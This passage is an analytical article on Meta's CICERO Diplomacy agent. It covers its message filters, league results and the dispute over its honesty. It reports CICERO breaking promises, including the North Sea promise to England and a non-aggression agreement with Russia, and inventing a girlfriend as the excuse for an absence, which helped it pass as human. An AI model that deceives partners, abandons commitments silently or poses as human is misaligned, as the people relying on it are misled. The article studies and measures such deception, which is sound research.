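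A set of 16 classifiers removed nonsensical messages, such as those referring to moves that had never happened. They rejected 53% of the messages they checked in the league games. None of the filters accounted for a message's long-term effect on a relationship. The planner modeled only dialogue's effect on the current turn's orders, which Bakhtin and colleagues list among CICERO's limitations.

### How good were the messages?

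Two expert Diplomacy players rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

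Adding the intent improved agreement with the plan by almost ten percentage points. "High quality" here meant notably better than an average human's message. The raters had co-written the paper and had picked the situations because they were interesting. They knew that a program had written every message, but not which version. Even with intents, nine of the 126 messages did not fit the plan. That is a higher rate than the 20 in 1,013 the team found in ordinary play, perhaps because interesting situations are also difficult.

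Games between programs were less useful for judging the messages. CICERO averaged 32.0% against six imitation agents that could talk, and removing the intents and all filters raised its score to 35.5%. This version sent more messages, and the imitation agents had learned to treat anyone who wrote to them often as a friend. When the team made standard CICERO send about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50.4%. Against six copies of CICERO, the same change raised its score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which was within the margin of error.

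### The league

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy against 82 people who did not know that one of the players was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate on each turn, and a game took about two hours. CICERO's average score was 25.8%. The par score of 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, is a better reference point than the opponents' average of 12.4%, which is just the remainder of the points divided among the other six players.

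CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it was second to a player who averaged 35.0% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. Chance had a large influence on these scores. Diplodocus's averages over 50 no-press games had a standard error of four percentage points, and there is no reason to expect CICERO's average over 40 games to be more precise.

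The short turns probably helped CICERO. It sometimes contradicted itself or misread the board, but Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that people didn't become suspicious because they were under time pressure and because humans make similar mistakes. The researchers expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder, because players discuss their plans in more detail.

It is hard to tell how much of the score came from negotiation. One indication is that CICERO and another player completed a supported move together 2.6 times per game, compared with 2.1 if CICERO had kept the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. The conversations thus improved coordination, but the human players in the same games completed 3.5 such moves per game.

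In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this further by running 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, only three of which could send messages. In some games the three wrote normally, and in others the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Meaningful messages gained them at most 0.2 supply centers on average over random ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. By comparison, playing France rather than Russia was worth 2.8 supply centers. This suggests that the content of the messages hardly mattered between copies of CICERO, but people may react differently.

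The same researchers also ran 24 games with people, who had ten minutes per turn and knew that a program was taking part. CICERO won 20 of them, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. CICERO and the humans tried to persuade others equally often, in about 8% of their messages. When CICERO suggested a move that a person had not been planning, the person made it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other humans. Players became quite good at recognizing CICERO as a game went on, so some of this gap may be because people were reluctant to follow a program's advice.

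## The dispute over CICERO's honesty, 2022 to 2026

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that they had reached human-level play while controlling CICERO's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Within a year, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read CICERO's game transcripts and called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. The two sides largely agree on which messages CICERO sent, but disagree about what counts as deception and what CICERO was planning when it made its promises.

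### What the team said

The word "largely" allowed for exceptions, and Bakhtin and colleagues admit that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Some team members made stronger public statements. Mike Lewis, one of the paper's corresponding authors, wrote on Twitter in 2022 that CICERO was designed to "never intentionally backstab", though it sometimes changed its plans.

Four of Wu's colleagues discussed CICERO's honesty in a Reddit session the team held as MetaAI_Official in December 2022. Alexander Miller wrote that CICERO might change its mind and not follow through on what it had discussed, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, the team's expert Diplomacy player, had watched the program's plans during games. He thought it only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and then changed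 its plan.

Jonathan Gray was more guarded, writing that CICERO checked its messages against its intended action and filtered out "the most egregious cases" of a mismatch, which implies that milder ones got through. Noam Brown restated the rule that CICERO wrote its messages from its real plan, but added that if it chose to attack a player, "it might strategically withhold details of its plans from that player".

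All four answers concern the moment when CICERO sends a message, and none includes a claim that it would tell a partner if its plan later changed. Wu does not appear to have commented publicly on CICERO's honesty, apart from co-writing the paper. Meta AI promoted CICERO's honesty with a video in which two team members discuss its "strength as a Diplomacy player through its use of honesty".

### The case against CICERO

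Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. They deliberately leave the deceiver's beliefs and desires out of the definition because it is hard to say whether a program has any. They ask instead whether people would call the same pattern of behavior deceptive in a human. Under this definition, CICERO's behavior can count as deception even if it did not intend to deceive.

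Park and colleagues also hold that a commitment is honest only if the speaker is sincere when making it and then keeps it. They argue that CICERO failed both conditions, and their main evidence of insincerity comes from a game in which it played France. CICERO agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this "premeditated deception".

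For the second part, they cite broken agreements. In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then attack Austria.

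That reply is weak evidence of CICERO's real reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues list explanations of CICERO's own actions among the things intents could not control, so the language model had to compose a reason that sounded plausible. The reason may still have been correct, since the planner did predict other players' attacks.

The last example is a false statement CICERO made about itself. Its servers failed for ten minutes during a game, and when CICERO returned, a player asked where it had been. CICERO answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues took the exchange from a post by Emily Dinan, a member of the CICERO team, and suggest that the answer may have helped CICERO by making it seem human.

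The team knew that the language model tended to invent details about personal life. Brown and colleagues explain that it did so because people often discuss such things in the training games. To make these inventions rarer, the team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet". The girlfriend was probably another such invention, since nothing in CICERO's planning dealt with its identity or with excuses for an absence. It would still count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition if such messages were a regular pattern, because imitating text is one of the outcomes they include.

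### The promise about the North Sea

The charge of premeditation, that CICERO never intended to keep its promise to England, is harder to prove than the others because it depends on what the program was planning when it made the promise. The definition of deception can be applied without answering that kind of question.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the episode, because CICERO approached England only after planning the attack with Germany. But the order of the messages does not show what CICERO planned when it wrote each one. CICERO revised its intent with every message, so it might have favored the invasion while talking to Germany, switched to supporting England, and then switched back. Two reversals in one short negotiation sound far-fetched for a person, but less so for a program that always picked the single best action, because a small change in its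 predictions can reverse the ranking of two plans of almost equal value. The explanation requires only one reversal if the first exchange with Germany left the decision open.

The promise was also conditional, and intents could not express conditions. The intent behind a message to England listed orders for France and England only. Bakhtin and colleagues had considered adding third parties' actions, but richer intents were harder to label in the training data and harder for the planner to choose. The language model must therefore have supplied the words "if anyone invades" from its training on human messages. CICERO might have been planning to support England in the North Sea, in which case the promise was sincere when CICERO made it. Or its planned orders might have had nothing to do with the North Sea, and the language model made up the whole offer.

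A third possibility is that CICERO was planning to help Germany all along, but the language model's message didn't reflect the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues say that hostile intents were sometimes unlike anything in the model's training, because people rarely tell a victim honestly about an attack. Given such an intent, the model may have produced the friendly message that people usually send. CICERO's filter for contradictions should have stopped it but was far from reliable. No part of CICERO would then have planned to lie, but the filter that compared messages by their effect on its score may have favored the false promise, since England would be easier to attack if it felt safe.

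CICERO's last message to Germany mentioned that England believed it had French support. The message looks the most damning, but it does not prove that CICERO had promised that support as a trick. When the language model generated a message to one player, it also had access to CICERO's conversations with the other five, so it could have accurately reported the promise to England from there. The message does confirm that England could no longer rely on the promise by then.

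Knowing the intent behind the message to England would do much to settle the matter. The notes to the released code, in ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, describe game files and visualizations but do not mention intents, and neither does the description of the data that Bakhtin and colleagues deposited with the paper. The game files include only conversations with players who agreed to publication, so a message that changed CICERO's plan could be missing. The trained models are public, so someone could replay the position to see which plans CICERO forms at each step. Because the program samples at random, a replay would show how likely each explanation is but not what the original plan was.

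On the available evidence, CICERO broke a promise to England. The stronger claim that it made the promise in order to leave England undefended has less support, because the planner had no way to choose a false promise.

### Is a change of plan deceptive?

The second part of Park and colleagues' test is stricter than most people's idea of honesty. Suppose Italy promises to support Austria, then notices a Turkish fleet approaching Naples. Italy keeps its fleet at home and tells Austria in time for Austria to change its orders. Italy fails the test because it did not keep its commitment, but few players would call it a liar. A fairer test would be whether Italy meant the promise and gave notice when its plans changed.

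CICERO does only slightly better on this fairer test, because nothing required it to correct an earlier promise when its plans changed. A partner who relied on an abandoned promise was as badly off as one who had believed a lie. Over a whole game, every promise might match CICERO's plan at the time and several partners still be misled.

Wongkamjan and colleagues use "lie" only for a statement that the speaker knows to be false or otherwise regards as deceptive. They call it a broken commitment when a player agrees to a move and then does not make it, which may be an honest mistake. But they still count a change of plans as deception if the player does not tell a partner, because the partner goes on to act on a false belief.

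Miller and Goff denied that CICERO lied, while Park and colleagues mostly showed that it broke commitments, so both could be right. "Largely honest" is a fair description if it means that CICERO's messages usually matched its plans when it sent them, but misleading if readers take it to mean that its partners could rely on what it told them.

### How often CICERO broke its word

Park and colleagues report "numerous examples" but do not count them. CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, so a handful of striking cases does not show whether it was usually reliable.

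Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between CICERO and people, in which the players exchanged 27,665 messages. The human players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or false. CICERO could not label its own messages, so the researchers also built an automatic detector. It translated messages into a formal notation for orders and flagged any promised order that the sender did not then give.

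| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Humans to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than CICERO. Co-author Jonathan May says in the Information Sciences Institute's *Deception, Persuasion and AI* that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and owes its strength to its choice of moves.

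The rates only partly support this. Per seat in each game, CICERO wrote about 205 messages and broke 1.3 flagged commitments, while humans wrote about 107 messages and broke 1.4, so nearly all of the difference in rates comes from CICERO's larger number of messages. The share of promises each side broke would be a better measure, but the published figures do not include the number of promises.

The detector was also unreliable. When the researchers checked it on about 4,800 messages, only 51% of its flags were correct, and it found 71% of the real cases. It searched for specific moves and used only the previous message as context, so it could miss a broken alliance. The non-aggression agreement with Russia is the kind of promise it was likely to miss.

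The players, however, suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying. People marked 45 of their own messages to other humans as lies. The recipients identified five of these and suspected another 157 messages that the senders had not marked.

People admitted to telling CICERO 273 lies, six times as many as they told each other. They wrote to it more than twice as often, so their rate of lying per message was between two and three times as high. Wongkamjan and colleagues think players lied to CICERO more freely because they believed it did not hold grudges.

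### What the players knew

The webDiplomacy site told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included programs, but the team did not tell the league players that CICERO was in their game. In a chat after one game, a player said they were suspicious of one of CICERO's accounts, but nothing came of it.

Brown and colleagues say they kept CICERO's identity secret to see whether it could pass as human, and because they expected people to treat a known program differently, which would make the test of its skill unfair. In earlier experiments without messages, several players had said they tried to identify the program so they could attack it. After the experiments, the team informed all participants, offered them ways to contact the researchers and asked for consent before publishing their conversations. Goff wrote on Reddit that the team had also considered how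 CICERO should handle conversation after games, for instance by having a person step in, but that every solution felt like "faking it".

The concern about fairness was reasonable. In the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players knew about the program and had to guess which powers it controlled. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, their guesses averaged 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. People who know a program is present can often identify it, and these players also lied to it more.

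The team could have disclosed part of the truth, as it had in the Diplodocus tournament, where it told players that one of the seven was a program but not which one. Doing so with CICERO would have weakened the test of whether it could pass as human. Because of the secrecy, CICERO's human opponents falsely believed it was human throughout, whatever it told them about its plans. The researchers were responsible for that belief, but the message about the girlfriend helped to maintain it. Park and colleagues call for laws that would require companies to disclose when people are dealing with a program. Brown and colleagues themselves mention such disclosure, in commercial and political uses, as one protection against the misuse of systems like CICERO.

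### Meta's reply and later research

The dispute reached a wider audience in May 2024, when the journal *Patterns* published a version of Park and colleagues' paper. Aron reports in *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?* that Park had thought the phrase "largely honest and helpful" sounded "suspiciously rosy and overconfident" because well-timed betrayal is so valuable in Diplomacy. Park now said that CICERO "had learned to be a master of deception".

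Meta told the *New York Post* that "the models our researchers built are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", as quoted in a 2024 article on the blog Prophecy Update. The statement concerns how far the findings apply outside the game and does not address the transcripts. Soon after CICERO's release, a commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Diplomacy AI* had made a similar point, comparing CICERO's betrayals to those of a computer opponent in the game *Civilization* that rolls dice to decide whether to break a peace treaty. The commenter thought CICERO's betrayals were too far removed from real life to matter.

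Park and colleagues present CICERO as a case in which developers tried to build an honest system and failed, which could happen in other settings too. Their argument does not require CICERO itself to be dangerous outside Diplomacy. This is a fair use of the example, as long as the cause of the failure is clear. Park told Aron that deception generally arises because it is the best way to perform well at the task a system is trained on. That explanation fits CICERO poorly, because its self-play training involved no messages and so could not reward it for sending false ones. Its language model learned to write from human games, including the lies in them, and its planner was free to abandon a promise. Those two facts can explain the examples of deception even if CICERO never learned that lying would improve its results.

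Later writers have often repeated the strong version of the charge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites the North Sea case as premeditated deception. It defines the ability to deceive as producing outputs that systematically misrepresent information when this brings some advantage. This definition is narrower than Park and colleagues', which does not require an advantage. It would probably exclude an invented girlfriend unless the invention helped CICERO in the game.

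Researchers have also used part of CICERO to detect deception by others. Suppose Austria is in a weak position and asks its ally Italy for a move that would secretly let Austria take Trieste. Italy may agree out of loyalty without working out the consequences. The method translates Austria's request into orders and uses CICERO's value network to estimate what each side would gain or lose if the two players act differently. A classifier then combines these estimates with the message's text to judge whether the proposal is deceptive.
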